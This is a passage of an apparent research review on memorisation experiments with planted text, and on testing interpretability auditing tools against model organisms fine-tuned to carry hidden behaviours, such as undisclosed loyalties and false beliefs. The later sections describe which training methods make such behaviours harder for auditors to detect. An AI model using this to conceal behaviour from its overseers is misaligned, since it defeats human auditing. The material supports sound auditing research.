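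To study superposition, they then used the sparse neurons as known features and trained an ordinary layer of 1,024 neurons to copy one sparse layer of 8,192. Each sparse neuron's activity was concentrated in about 20 ordinary neurons, while each ordinary neuron drew mostly on about 150 sparse ones. One ordinary neuron combined body parts, expressions of time and two other unrelated patterns. Sparse neurons that were often active together tended to share more of the same ordinary neurons. Elhage and colleagues saw something similar in the toy networks that had the least room for their features, but the features here were learned from language rather than chosen by a researcher.

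Korznikov and colleagues used the same layer to test a sparse autoencoder with exactly the right number of latents and the right number active at a time. The average cosine similarity between each neuron's true output direction and the closest learned one was only 0.465, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles. A transcoder, which predicts the layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing the output from itself, reached 0.709. The autoencoder's result supports the finding from *SynthSAEBench* that autoencoders can miss features even when the data fit their assumptions.

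Circuits in larger models may be more complex. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025), another interpretability study that trained its models on TinyStories, expects only fairly simple circuits from such a corpus. Korznikov and colleagues likewise say that models of this size cannot represent abstract reasoning or world knowledge.

But simplified text is not essential for this kind of work. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) studied a four-layer, 67-million-parameter model trained on the Pile. They divided the model's weights into small parts so that only a few matter for any one input. They describe these parts as highly interpretable, and traced how some produce gendered pronouns and closing brackets. Their method differs from that of Korznikov and colleagues, so the two studies do not show which corpus leads to more interpretable models.

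### Two invented categories

Researchers can also use simple stories as a background for facts they want to control. In *LECAT*, Mun, Sap and Elazar (2026) invented two kinds of thing, "valins", which are poor, and "pezzdens", which are fast. They added text about them at every hundredth sample of a TinyStories dataset with 2.1 million samples, or about 21,000 times per pass. They then trained a 68-million-parameter model from scratch for four passes, so everything it learned about valins and pezzdens must have come from the added text.

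Mun and colleagues varied how this text expressed the association. In their example of a real category, airplanes, the text could repeat that airplanes are fast, describe a fast red airplane, mention a slow airplane without explanation, or give a reason for its slowness, such as a broken engine.

For each test phrase, they calculated

score = log P(target word) − log P(most likely word)

If the model gives "fast" a probability of 0.2 after "pezzdens are" and "big" is the most likely word at 0.4, the score is log 0.5, or about −0.69. A score of 0 means that "fast" is the most likely word.

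The score for the plain phrase is their measure of memorisation, which is different from Feldman's memorisation score. If the model generalises, an irrelevant detail ("red airplanes") should leave the score about the same, and a contradictory one ("slow airplanes") should lower it. If the model is sensitive to context, a mention of strong engines should raise the score and a mention of broken engines should lower it. The order, from highest to lowest, should be strengthening context, plain phrase, irrelevant detail, weakening context and contradiction. The pass rate is the share of neighbouring pairs in this order that the model ranks correctly.

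| Added text | Overall pass rate | Irrelevant detail leaves the score about the same |
|---|---|---|
| All types, shuffled | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| All types, easy to hard | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Contexts that strengthen or weaken | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| Plain repetition | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| Individual examples | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Unexplained exceptions | 0.41 | 0.17 |

Repetition taught the model the basic association, but only rigidly. The model kept the association when the phrase included an irrelevant detail, but a context that should strengthen it raised the score in only 3% of comparisons. With text about contexts, this figure was 62%, but the model was much worse at ignoring irrelevant details. Mun and colleagues conclude that flexible knowledge requires both kinds of text.

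The advantage of the mixture is small, and its overall pass rate is about what random ordering would give. Pass rates differ greatly and consistently between the tests. Every model usually ranked an irrelevant detail above a weakening context (86 to 97%) but rarely ranked a weakening context above a contradiction (1 to 13%). The wording may explain part of this. In the airplane examples, the weakening context is a phrase between the noun and the verb ("with broken engines"), while irrelevant and contradictory details are single adjectives. A model that associates the noun and verb less strongly whenever a phrase separates them would show the same pattern without understanding the phrase. The experiment also covers only two categories, and its confidence intervals measure variation between saved stages of training, not between separate training runs.

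Mun and colleagues ran similar tests with 199 real associations on Pythia and OLMo 3, two model families trained on natural text. Associations that often appeared in the training data as plain repetition tended to have lower pass rates, as in the controlled experiment. But these correlations were weak (between −0.04 and −0.14), and none was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Like the TinyStories models, these models rarely ranked a weakening context above a contradiction. But they ranked irrelevant details above weakening contexts only 45 to 58% of the time, while the TinyStories models almost always did.

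## Planted text inside natural training corpora

Mun and colleagues planted their two invented categories in children's stories, which contain few rare facts of their own. Researchers can also keep a web corpus intact, including its long tail, and control only a small amount of text that they add.

*The Secret Sharer* (2018) describes an early version of this design. The researchers added one sentence to a standard English corpus, "the random number is" followed by nine random digits, and trained a small language model on the result. Researchers call such a made-up string a canary. To measure memorisation, they rank the planted number among all possible numbers by the probability that the model gives each one, and calculate

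exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank)

With a billion candidates, exposure is 0 for the lowest-ranked number and about 30 for the highest. The planted number's exposure reached 3 after one pass through the data, which put it in the top eighth of candidates, and 8 after three passes, which put it in the top 1 in 256.

### Paired models with and without the planted text

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained language models in pairs. The standard model in each pair was trained on filtered web text, and the perturbed model on the same text with extra items planted in it. The eight core models cover every combination of two sizes (1 and 8 billion parameters), two corpora (100 and 500 billion tokens) and two versions (standard and perturbed).

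The planted items include passages from public-domain books and recent Wikipedia articles, made-up biographies, court cases, chat logs and questions from standard tests of language models. Each item was randomly assigned to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, with fewer items at the higher counts. The roughly 818,000 insertions average about 98 tokens each and total 79.9 million tokens, which is 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger one. Models trained with the insertions did no worse on tests of general ability than models trained without them.

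An item with no planted copies is useful for comparison only if it has no natural copies either. Wei and colleagues therefore searched the web text for the planted items and removed 7,540 matching documents. When a short item had too many accidental matches, they dropped it instead of removing the documents.

They also made the insertions look like ordinary documents. A training sequence normally consists of several documents separated by markers. The researchers placed each item in a gap between two documents and then cut the sequence back to its usual length. The one small remaining difference is that a planted item never runs over from one training sequence into the next, as natural documents sometimes do.

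### Why random copy counts matter

In a natural corpus, text with many copies, such as a software licence, is often easy to predict anyway. A difference in how well a model predicts text with many copies and text with few therefore has two parts:

observed difference = effect of repetition + difference that would exist without it

Suppose a model's loss is 2 bits per token on a licence and 5 bits per token on an old diary before it trains on either. After it trains on 64 copies of the licence, its loss on the licence falls to 1 bit per token. That is 4 bits lower than its loss on the diary, but repetition accounts for only 1 of those bits.

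Assigning copy counts at random gives every group a similar mixture of licences and diaries. Suppose each group would average 3.5 bits without copies. If the group with 64 copies averages 2.5 bits after training and the group with none still averages 3.5, repetition lowered the average by 1 bit. Chance can still make the groups unequal, especially the small groups with 256 copies.

This design also needs much less computation than training thousands of networks, as Feldman and Zhang did, because a single run contains items with every number of copies. But it gives an average effect for each group rather than a reliable memorisation score for each passage. The standard model was trained without a given passage, but with only two runs to compare, any difference also reflects random variation and the effects of all the other insertions.

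### Copies of one item can affect another

The comparison assumes that copies of one item do not change the result for another. To check this, Wei and colleagues trained three smaller models, each with planted text from only one domain (copyright, privacy or test questions). Each model's results for its own domain matched those of the model trained on all three.

Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, combined ten diverse experiments in one training run of 210 billion tokens, changing 1.8% of the data. They reproduced the findings of five earlier studies. To test whether the experiments interacted, they continued training existing models on the experiments' data and found negligible interactions.

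Both checks mainly concern insertions of different kinds, and items of the same kind may affect each other more. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models (gave trained models further training) on emails containing secret four-digit codes. When every code appeared twice, exposure stayed at the level expected without training. Codes that appeared twice had clearly higher exposure when other codes appeared up to 64 times. The two designs also differed in the total number of codes shown, and fine-tuning may behave differently from pretraining.

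A shared template is one possible explanation. *Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based method* (2024) warns that a model may learn the common pattern of such canaries and represent them in partly the same way. Many of Hubble's biographies also share a template. Planting some of Hubble's test questions slightly raised accuracy on the unplanted ones in one collection and slightly lowered it in another.

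### Copy count, corpus size and timing

The table gives results for Hubble's 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens. Each figure is the probability that a planted item has a lower loss than an item from the same source that was not planted, so 0.5 means comparing losses is no better than guessing which item was in the training data.

| Copies | Passages from little-known books | Biographies | Test questions |
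|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A passage planted only once, like a singleton in natural data, leaves only a faint trace. Because passages vary a lot in difficulty, a figure of 0.54 means that it is hard to tell whether a particular passage was in the training data, though a single copy may still have an effect on average. In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, one copy raised accuracy on the planted questions in three of the test collections.

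In Feldman's theory, memorising a singleton helps with later examples of the same kind. Training on the planted questions brought little or no improvement on other questions from the same test. This is weak evidence against the theory, because questions from one test often concern unrelated facts and so may not be of the same kind.

Models memorised the same planted items less when the corpus was larger. On nearly all tasks, memorisation rose more slowly with the number of copies in the model trained on 500 billion tokens than in the one trained on 100 billion. Wei and colleagues call this dilution and conclude that memorisation depends on how frequent an item is relative to the size of the corpus. If so, 256 copies in the larger corpus should have about the same effect as 51 in the smaller one. Two corpus sizes clearly show the direction of the effect but are too few to test such an exact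 rule.

Forgetting may explain part of the dilution. The larger corpus increases the average distance between the 256 copies from about 390 million tokens to about 2 billion, so the model has more time to forget one copy before the next appears.

To study forgetting, the researchers trained six 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens and planted the items only during one half or one quarter of training. The final model had not memorised items planted only in the first quarter. It memorised more when the items were planted only in the last quarter than when they were spread throughout training. Packing the copies into one quarter also places them four times closer together, which may have contributed to the second result. But the spacing is the same in the first-quarter and last-quarter models, so the difference between them comes from timing.

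*Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* (2022) had earlier reported the same pattern in speech data. The exposure of canaries with 20 copies fell from 14.0 to 5.6 within 10,000 training steps of their removal from the data, which made them about 330 times harder to guess. After another 40,000 steps, their exposure was roughly 2.

These results suggest that chance partly determines whether a model retains rare text from a natural corpus. If a fact occurs once in the corpus and training makes only one pass, the model sees it only once. Whether the final model retains the fact may depend on where the document fell in the training order.

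### Long excerpts from books

Loss can reveal weak memorisation, but copyright disputes are usually about whether a model can reproduce a text. Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, added 8,192-token excerpts from public-domain books to educational web text and trained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on 83 billion tokens. They repeated the excerpts between 1 and 128 times, with 500 excerpts at each copy count.

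They then gave the models the first 50 tokens of each excerpt. With 128 copies, the largest model reproduced the next 8,000 tokens perfectly for 248 of the 500 excerpts. With 32 copies, it did so for 46. With 8 copies, it reproduced only 50 tokens, and only for two excerpts. With fewer than 8 copies, no model reproduced 50 tokens of any excerpt.

This supports the doubts that Dentan and colleagues raised about verbatim memorisation of strings with few copies. But zero successes in 500 attempts is compatible with a true rate of about 0.6%, and a web corpus contains a great many passages with few copies. The test also used the most favourable starting point for the prompt, and the models reproduced much less when it began a little further into the excerpt.

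*Apertus* (2025) reports a much larger test with the same method. Apertus is a family of open models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. Neither model reproduced the planted books more than it would by chance. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the average overlap between its continuations and the true text was 0.188 with 128 copies in the training data and 0.178 with none.

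The developers had used Goldfish loss, which leaves about 2% of the tokens out of the training loss. The model never learns to predict those tokens, so any passage it starts to recite should diverge from the original. In smaller models trained on 83 billion tokens, this method greatly reduced verbatim recall compared with ordinary training.

In the full-size models, dilution might have been enough to prevent memorization. If only relative frequency mattered, 128 copies in 15 trillion tokens would be equivalent to 0.7 copies in 83 billion. The developers also stopped planting the books after at most 12 trillion tokens, which left time for the models to forget them. It is unclear how much Goldfish loss contributed, because there is no model of the same size trained without it for comparison.

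Among the most strongly memorised 5% of excerpts, those planted in the first 9 trillion tokens were memorised better than those planted later, which seems to contradict Hubble's result on timing. But the two periods used different excerpts, which *Apertus* warns may differ in complexity. The developers did not randomise the books or their natural copies between periods, so this comparison has the weaknesses of an observational study.

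### Near-copies and paraphrases

The Apertus models came close to reproducing only 22 of 10,672 planted excerpts, all from famous works such as the Bible and Shakespeare's plays. These works also appeared many times elsewhere in the training data, so counting exact copies of the planted excerpts misses some of the models' exposure to the text.

Goldfish loss leaves some tokens out of the training loss, and a fixed calculation on the 50 tokens before each token determines whether it is left out. Identical copies of a text therefore omit the same tokens, but a different line break changes the calculation. If each version omits its own 2% of tokens, only about 0.04% of tokens are omitted from both, and the model can learn nearly the whole text from the two versions together. An experiment with only exact copies would have overestimated how well the method protects natural text.

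In a more extreme case, Bordt and Pawelczyk repeated earlier work and found that their model completed 74.4% of the test sequences word for word, although none of these sequences had appeared word for word in its training data. Counting exact copies in the training data can therefore be a poor way to predict what a model can reproduce.

Hubble includes models trained on paraphrases instead of exact copies. Given only a person's name, the 8-billion-parameter paraphrase model recovered personal details more accurately than the model trained on exact copies, at least for biographies repeated many times. Varied wording seems to make a fact easier to retrieve from a new question. But a model trained on paraphrased questions from one widely used test failed to answer the originals.

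### Invented events in ordinary web styles

*FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) surrounds each planted fact with related text. The researchers had GPT-4o invent events and write about each one in the style of news articles, social media posts, encyclopedia entries, corporate documents and blogs. GPT-4o also wrote questions about the events, and the researchers kept only those it could not answer without the documents, so that general knowledge was not enough to answer them.

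They then fine-tuned existing language models on batches with 5% fiction and 95% web text. The models soon reproduced the training documents word for word, but almost never the withheld ones. They also got better at answering questions about the events. But with 50% or 100% fiction, they seemed only to memorise the wording.

Training on structured lists of the facts improved answers the least, even though the lists state each fact most directly. This agrees with Hubble's results on paraphrased biographies. But the lists were also a smaller dataset, so the models repeated them more often in the same number of steps, and the comparison does not isolate the effect of variety. Kirchenbauer and colleagues add that some of the improvement may come from the general patterns of the fictional documents rather than the particular facts.

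The Apertus developers planted a modified version of this dataset in their pretraining data, with 100 events and 15 documents per event. They repeated some of the documents 10, 100 or 1,000 times and withheld others, so researchers can later test the model on an event without relying on the wording of a repeated document. The training data also contain canaries made of random tokens, random characters and invented personal details.

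### The same excerpts in a different order

The arrangement of a text can matter as much as the number of copies. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (von Arx and Dieudonné, 2026) compares two ways of training a 3-billion-parameter model. In ordinary training, the model predicts each token from the preceding text. In fill-in-the-middle training, often used for code-completion models, the end of a document is placed before its middle, so the model can use the text on both sides to predict the middle.

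The researchers planted 12 groups of 2,810 book excerpts in FineWeb text, with 1 to 128 copies per excerpt. They balanced the groups by how predictable each excerpt was to a model trained only on FineWeb. This guards against the chance differences that pure random assignment can leave.

To test the models, they took ten short spans from each excerpt and used the 100 tokens before each span as a prompt. They counted a span as extractable if the model gave the next 32 tokens a combined probability of at least 0.1%. Out of about 337,000 spans, 3,279 were extractable after ordinary training and 2,230 after fill-in-the-middle training.

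The ranking of the two methods reversed at 128 copies. Extraction levelled off under ordinary training but kept rising roughly linearly under fill-in-the-middle training. Ordinary training presents every copy in the same order, whereas fill-in-the-middle training splits each copy at new points. Von Arx and Dieudonné suggest that this variety spreads the model's predictions over many partial reconstructions, which slows memorisation at first. A result such as "64 copies are enough" therefore applies only to a particular way of training and testing.

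### How closely planted text resembles the long tail

Random strings are convenient because a model can't guess them, but they are poor substitutes for rare natural text, such as a description of an obscure village or an entry in an old diary. Bordt and Pawelczyk found that canaries (planted sequences) made of rare tokens were the easiest to memorise, followed by those written by a language model and then those made of randomly chosen tokens.

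The secret in a canary also usually can't be copied from the surrounding text. When Schwarzschild and colleagues put the code in both the prompt and the answer, the models learned to copy it and could not recall it later, even after many repetitions. Copying had a similar effect in Chan and colleagues' Omniglot experiment, and natural documents often make it possible.

| Difference from natural rare text | Designs that reduce it | What remains |
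|---|---|---|
| Random strings have no grammar or meaning | Book excerpts in Hubble, Apertus and the fill-in-the-middle experiment | Old books differ from most web pages |
| All copies are identical | Paraphrases in Hubble, varied documents in FictionalQA | A language model wrote the variants |
| Nothing related surrounds the item | Several documents per event in FictionalQA | The events have no links to the rest of the corpus |

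Two other designs make planted items less isolated by connecting them to real text. Hubble includes passages from both popular and little-known books, because web pages are more likely to discuss the popular ones. The smaller models memorised both equally well, and the larger models memorised the popular books only slightly better. The Apertus developers also planted false facts about Pokémon characters, with 50 documents for each fact. There is plenty of natural text about these characters, most of it presumably correct, so the false facts resemble the mistakes in a web corpus more closely than a random label does.

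None of these designs includes a whole planted tail. To test Feldman's theory, researchers could invent thousands of kinds of animal whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, describe several individuals of some kinds and only one of others, and then ask the model about individuals that never appeared. Some of the kinds would have to be related, since knowledge of one rare bird may help a model to understand another. Researchers could measure whether storing the only example of a kind improves predictions for that kind, and how much of the benefit the model would get from related kinds without storing it.

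### From behaviour to the inside of the model

The main results from these datasets describe what a model predicts, answers or reproduces. They do not show whether a passage that appears 64 times gets its own direction in the activations, as repeated examples did in the toy networks of Henighan and colleagues. Wei and colleagues suggest using their planted items to study this question.

Von Arx and Dieudonné examined attention weights while the models predicted a span. The fill-in-the-middle model gave 64.6% of its attention to the prompt and the rest to earlier tokens of the span, while the ordinary model gave 60.4% to the prompt. The difference fits the idea that ordinary training encourages a model to continue a long recitation from its own previous words, but attention weights alone are not enough to determine where the model stores the text.

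Hubble can also be used to test methods for removing memorised text from a trained model. The researchers took the passages and biographies with 256 copies and tried to erase half of them while keeping the rest. They tested three methods, two of which change the model's internal representations. All three damaged the model's memory of the half it was supposed to keep. Similar passages may share parts of the network, or the methods may be too crude to separate them.

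*Memorization Sinks* (2025) describes a smaller experiment that compares removing natural text with removing canaries. One model was trained on 100 children's stories, each repeated 128 times, and another on 100 stories with random tokens attached as canaries, also repeated 128 times. The researchers then tried to find and switch off the parts of each network responsible for the repeated text. They warn that the random tokens may be less representative of the documents that language models memorise, so a method that removes canaries may not remove natural passages.

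*From Representation to Readout* (2026) looks for traces of training data in a model's activations. Using three benchmarks, the researchers trained a simple classifier on each layer to predict whether a text had been in the training set. They wanted to know whether training on a text changes the information in the activations or only how later parts of the model use it. Randomly assigning texts to the training set is especially valuable for such a test, because a classifier can otherwise succeed by detecting differences in topic or date between the two sets.

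## Interpretability tools tested on models fine-tuned with narrow synthetic data

Researchers also look inside models to audit them, which means searching for unwanted behaviour that the developers may not know about. If a tool finds nothing in an ordinary model, researchers can't tell whether the model has no hidden behaviour or the tool missed it. They therefore test auditing tools on model organisms, which are models they have trained to have a known behaviour. As with artificial activations, they can then compare the tool's output with the right answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) includes 56 such models. Each has one of 14 behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty, and does not disclose it when asked.

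Researchers usually make a model organism by fine-tuning a finished chat model on text about one behaviour, often written by another language model. The text may be demonstrations, which are chats where the assistant shows the behaviour, or synthetic documents that describe it, such as invented news articles. Sheshadri and colleagues found that models trained on synthetic documents were easier to audit than those trained on demonstrations.

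Such data are even narrower than the set of 100 CoinRun levels. A dataset that teaches a model false facts about cakes covers only cake baking, which is one of a great many subjects in a web corpus. Cloud and Slocum (2025), in *Narrow finetuning is different*, point out that the training loss on such data does not measure most of what the model does, so its other behaviour can change in odd ways without penalty.

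### Traces in unrelated text

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed that this kind of training affects a model even on text that has nothing to do with the behaviour. They ran the original and the fine-tuned model on the same 10,000 passages of ordinary text and recorded the middle-layer activations at the first five tokens. For each token position j, they calculated

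δⱼ = average over passages of (fine-tuned activation at j − original activation at j)

Differences that depend on the passage tend to cancel when averaged. If they vary independently between passages, averaging over 10,000 passages shrinks them about 100-fold, while a shift that occurs on every passage keeps its full size.

The researchers turned δ into words by inserting it into the model's activations on a simple prompt and recording which tokens the model predicted. In a model that had learned false facts about cakes, the most likely token was "Culinary". They also steered models by adding a multiple of δ to the activations during text generation. When they steered a model trained to prefer cats and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its response mentioned a cosy cat coffee.

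The tests covered 33 model organisms, based on seven language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had been trained on harmful advice, six had been trained to play a game in which they hid a secret word, and one had acquired a preference for cats from lists of numbers. An agent based on GPT-5 then tried to work out what each model had been fine-tuned to do, and another language model graded its answer from 1 to 5.

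| What the agent had | Grade 2 or higher (roughly, the right subject) | Grade 4 or higher (specific details) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answers and up to 50 prompts of its own | 39% | 1% |
| Traces, no prompts of its own | 82% | 24% |
| Traces and up to 5 prompts of its own | 91% | 30% |

The traces were strong enough to stand out from the effects of ordinary chat training. Minder and colleagues tested this for five false facts in two models by comparing each fine-tuned model with a version from before its chat training. The agent did about as well as it had earlier, although δ now also included the changes from chat training.

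They suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by representing cakes all the time, since there is no other text in training on which doing so would raise the loss. To test this, they replaced the component of the fine-tuned activations along δ with the corresponding component from the original model. All three models they tested became worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents, and two became better at predicting ordinary text. In the third, replacing almost any direction did some damage, so the test on ordinary text was inconclusive.

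If uniform data cause the traces, adding unrelated text should weaken them. The researchers kept the number of fine-tuning documents at 40,000 and added up to 80,000 texts from C4. Even 4,000 extra texts weakened the traces considerably, and with 40,000 the agent's average grade was never above 2. But in one model, Llama 3.2 1B, the false beliefs also weakened, so the behaviour may have been harder to find partly because it was weaker.

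### The same behaviour trained in seven ways

*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) addressed this problem by comparing models that show a behaviour about equally often. The study used three harmless behaviours: giving false advice about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, and mentioning submarines in discussions of military subjects.

The researchers trained each behaviour into OLMo 2 1B, an open model whose training data are public, in seven ways. In three, they fine-tuned the finished model on synthetic documents, demonstrations, or preference pairs. A preference pair is two answers to the same prompt, and training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. Three more ways used the same kinds of data with an equal amount of unrelated data added. In the seventh, called integrated training, they repeated the preference stage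 of OLMo's original training, but changed or added pairs so that less than 2.5% of the roughly 378,000 pairs carried the behaviour. They also trained versions based on Gemma 3 1B, for a total of 61 models.

The researchers adjusted the learning rate and the amount of training until the models showed the behaviour at similar rates on relevant prompts. They then applied several tools, including the logit lens, which uses the model's output step to translate activations into tokens. The table gives the results for the submarine models. To calculate each score, the researchers applied the lens to activation differences, added up the probabilities of the submarine-related tokens among the top 100, and averaged the totals over token positions.

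| Training method | Answers with the behaviour | Logit-lens score |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated preference pairs | 80.5% | 0.034 |
| Preference pairs with unrelated data | 77.5% | 0.095 |
| Preference pairs alone | 74.9% | 0.208 |
| Demonstrations with unrelated data | 76.6% | 0.162 |
| Demonstrations alone | 75.2% | 0.687 |

The highest score is 20 times the lowest, although the model with the lowest score mentions submarines slightly more often. The table leaves out the models trained on synthetic documents, because their ordinary answers already revealed the behaviour.

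The trained OLMo models are less closely matched on Italian food. They showed this preference in 9.2 to 14.5% of answers, compared with 3.0% for the original model. Training therefore increased the preference by nearly twice as much in the model where it was strongest as in the one where it was weakest, which could explain some of the differences between them.

Two other tools, steering and the activation oracle (a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations), usually found less in the integrated models. With both tools, the integrated model had the lowest or second-lowest score for essentially every behaviour and base model. The other methods had no consistent order, and rankings sometimes changed between OLMo and Gemma.

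Italian food was an exception in the logit lens results. The integrated model scored highest, at 0.024, and the next best scored 0.019. However, the 0.024 came from the middle layer, where Szablewski and colleagues report that scores for this behaviour did not exceed their noise estimate. In the second-to-last layer, the integrated model scored 0.003, and the model trained on preference pairs with unrelated data scored 0.019. The exception is therefore weak evidence that integrated training can make a behaviour easier to find.

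Sparse autoencoders did worse than the other tools. On prompts unrelated to the behaviour, only one of 12 Gemma models scored above the noise, and only slightly. This test used a single ready-made autoencoder with about 16,000 latents, so the result is weak evidence about larger ones.

The source of the training data also affected how hard the behaviour was to find. For one set of submarine models, Szablewski and colleagues took preference pairs from an existing dataset and had a language model add submarines to the preferred answers. For another set, a language model wrote the pairs from scratch. The behaviour was generally harder to find in the second set, even though its training data were entirely synthetic. The researchers did not identify which properties of the data made the difference.

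They also trained 96 "student" models on answers written by other models, most of which were the model organisms. Activation oracles identified the behaviour 16.3% of the time in students of trained model organisms, compared with 41.1% in the model organisms. The drop could be because students learn from a model's ordinary answers rather than from the original fine-tuning text, which may have an unusual style. This suggests that the tools partly detect the style of the training data in standard model organisms.

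### Disagreement about mixing in other data

When Szablewski and colleagues held the behaviour constant, adding unrelated data no longer reliably made it harder to find. Across eight comparisons with activation oracles on OLMo, the added data made the behaviour much harder to find in two and much easier to find in two, and it made little difference in the other four.

The two studies may disagree because they held different things constant. Minder and colleagues fixed the number of documents about the behaviour, whereas Szablewski and colleagues fixed how often the trained model showed it. In the OLMo cake models trained on preference pairs, reaching a similar rate took about 6,750 cake examples when unrelated data was mixed in and 2,688 when it wasn't. The extra examples may have restored some of the trace that mixing would otherwise have removed. This can't be the whole explanation, because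 in two of Minder and colleagues' models the traces weakened with much less loss of the false beliefs. The studies also used different unrelated data and different tools.

In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) advise against adding chat data unless there is another reason to. They trained models to make biased medical decisions, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients. Adding chat data made the models' written reasoning less like the original model's in all six comparisons. With one chat dataset, 11.1% of the reasoning was in bullet lists, compared with 1.5% for the original model. These models' activations had almost no readable traces even before chat data was added, so adding it could not reduce them much.

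Wang and colleagues also found that damage from fine-tuning can hide a behaviour. They re-tested 19 of the OLMo models from *The Model Organism Lottery* and found that the logit lens tended to reveal more in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.76). A tool could therefore fail on a model organism because the model is damaged rather than because the behaviour is realistically hard to find. But the models also differed in training method, which could affect both how much knowledge they kept and how much the logit lens revealed. In the medical models, whether the relationship was positive or negative depended on the bias.

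To limit the damage, Wang and colleagues average the weights of the original and fine-tuned models:

new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × fine-tuned weights

With q = 0.8, a model with an age bias showed the bias about as often as the fully fine-tuned model, while its general abilities moved closer to the original model's. At q = 0.6 and below, the bias became too weak. The paper did not show that averaging alone changes what auditing tools find.

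### Narrow goals in real post-training

One objection to these criticisms is that companies also train chat models for narrow purposes, such as refusing certain requests or keeping to a persona, so a strong trace may sometimes be realistic. A commenter on *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, an online post about damage to narrowly fine-tuned models, compares these models' exaggerated behaviours to Claude's preoccupation with being Claude. The commenter still thinks the behaviours are too conspicuous for a hard test of auditing, but sees no problem with using the models for some other research.

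Minder and colleagues found that broad chat training left few or no traces that their method could detect. Models adapted to a specialised domain of images and text had weaker traces than the model organisms, but some were still detectable. Narrow stages of real training may therefore leave readable traces, though probably fainter than those in model organisms.

Companies usually train a model on many goals, even when one of them is narrow, and integrated training imitates this. More than 97% of the preference pairs did not contain the behaviour, so a model that represented submarines all the time would probably do worse on most of its training data. This makes integrated training a harder test and, given the mixed results of adding unrelated text, perhaps a more reliable one.

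A tool that fails this test can miss a behaviour that appears in 80% of a model's answers on the relevant subject, so relying on it to find rarer behaviours from natural data would be risky. Passing the test is weaker evidence of how a tool would perform on natural data, because the tested behaviour comes from a clean contrast. In the cake data, the two answers in each pair differed only in one false fact. A natural bias might come from thousands of web pages that express it in different ways, alongside others that contradict it. Szablewski and colleagues changed only the preference stage and expect behaviours from earlier stages to be harder to detect. Researchers could test this by planting varied examples of a behaviour during pretraining.

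In these tests, the investigating model is also told that fine-tuning has introduced a behaviour. The tests therefore measure how well a tool identifies a behaviour known to exist, and provide much less evidence about how often it would raise a false alarm on a model with no such behaviour.

The best results also depended on comparing the model with a version that lacked the behaviour. For the submarine model trained on demonstrations alone, the logit-lens score was 0.687 with this comparison and about 0.00001 without it. If a behaviour develops gradually during pretraining, the only earlier versions are partly trained models, which differ from the finished one in many other ways.
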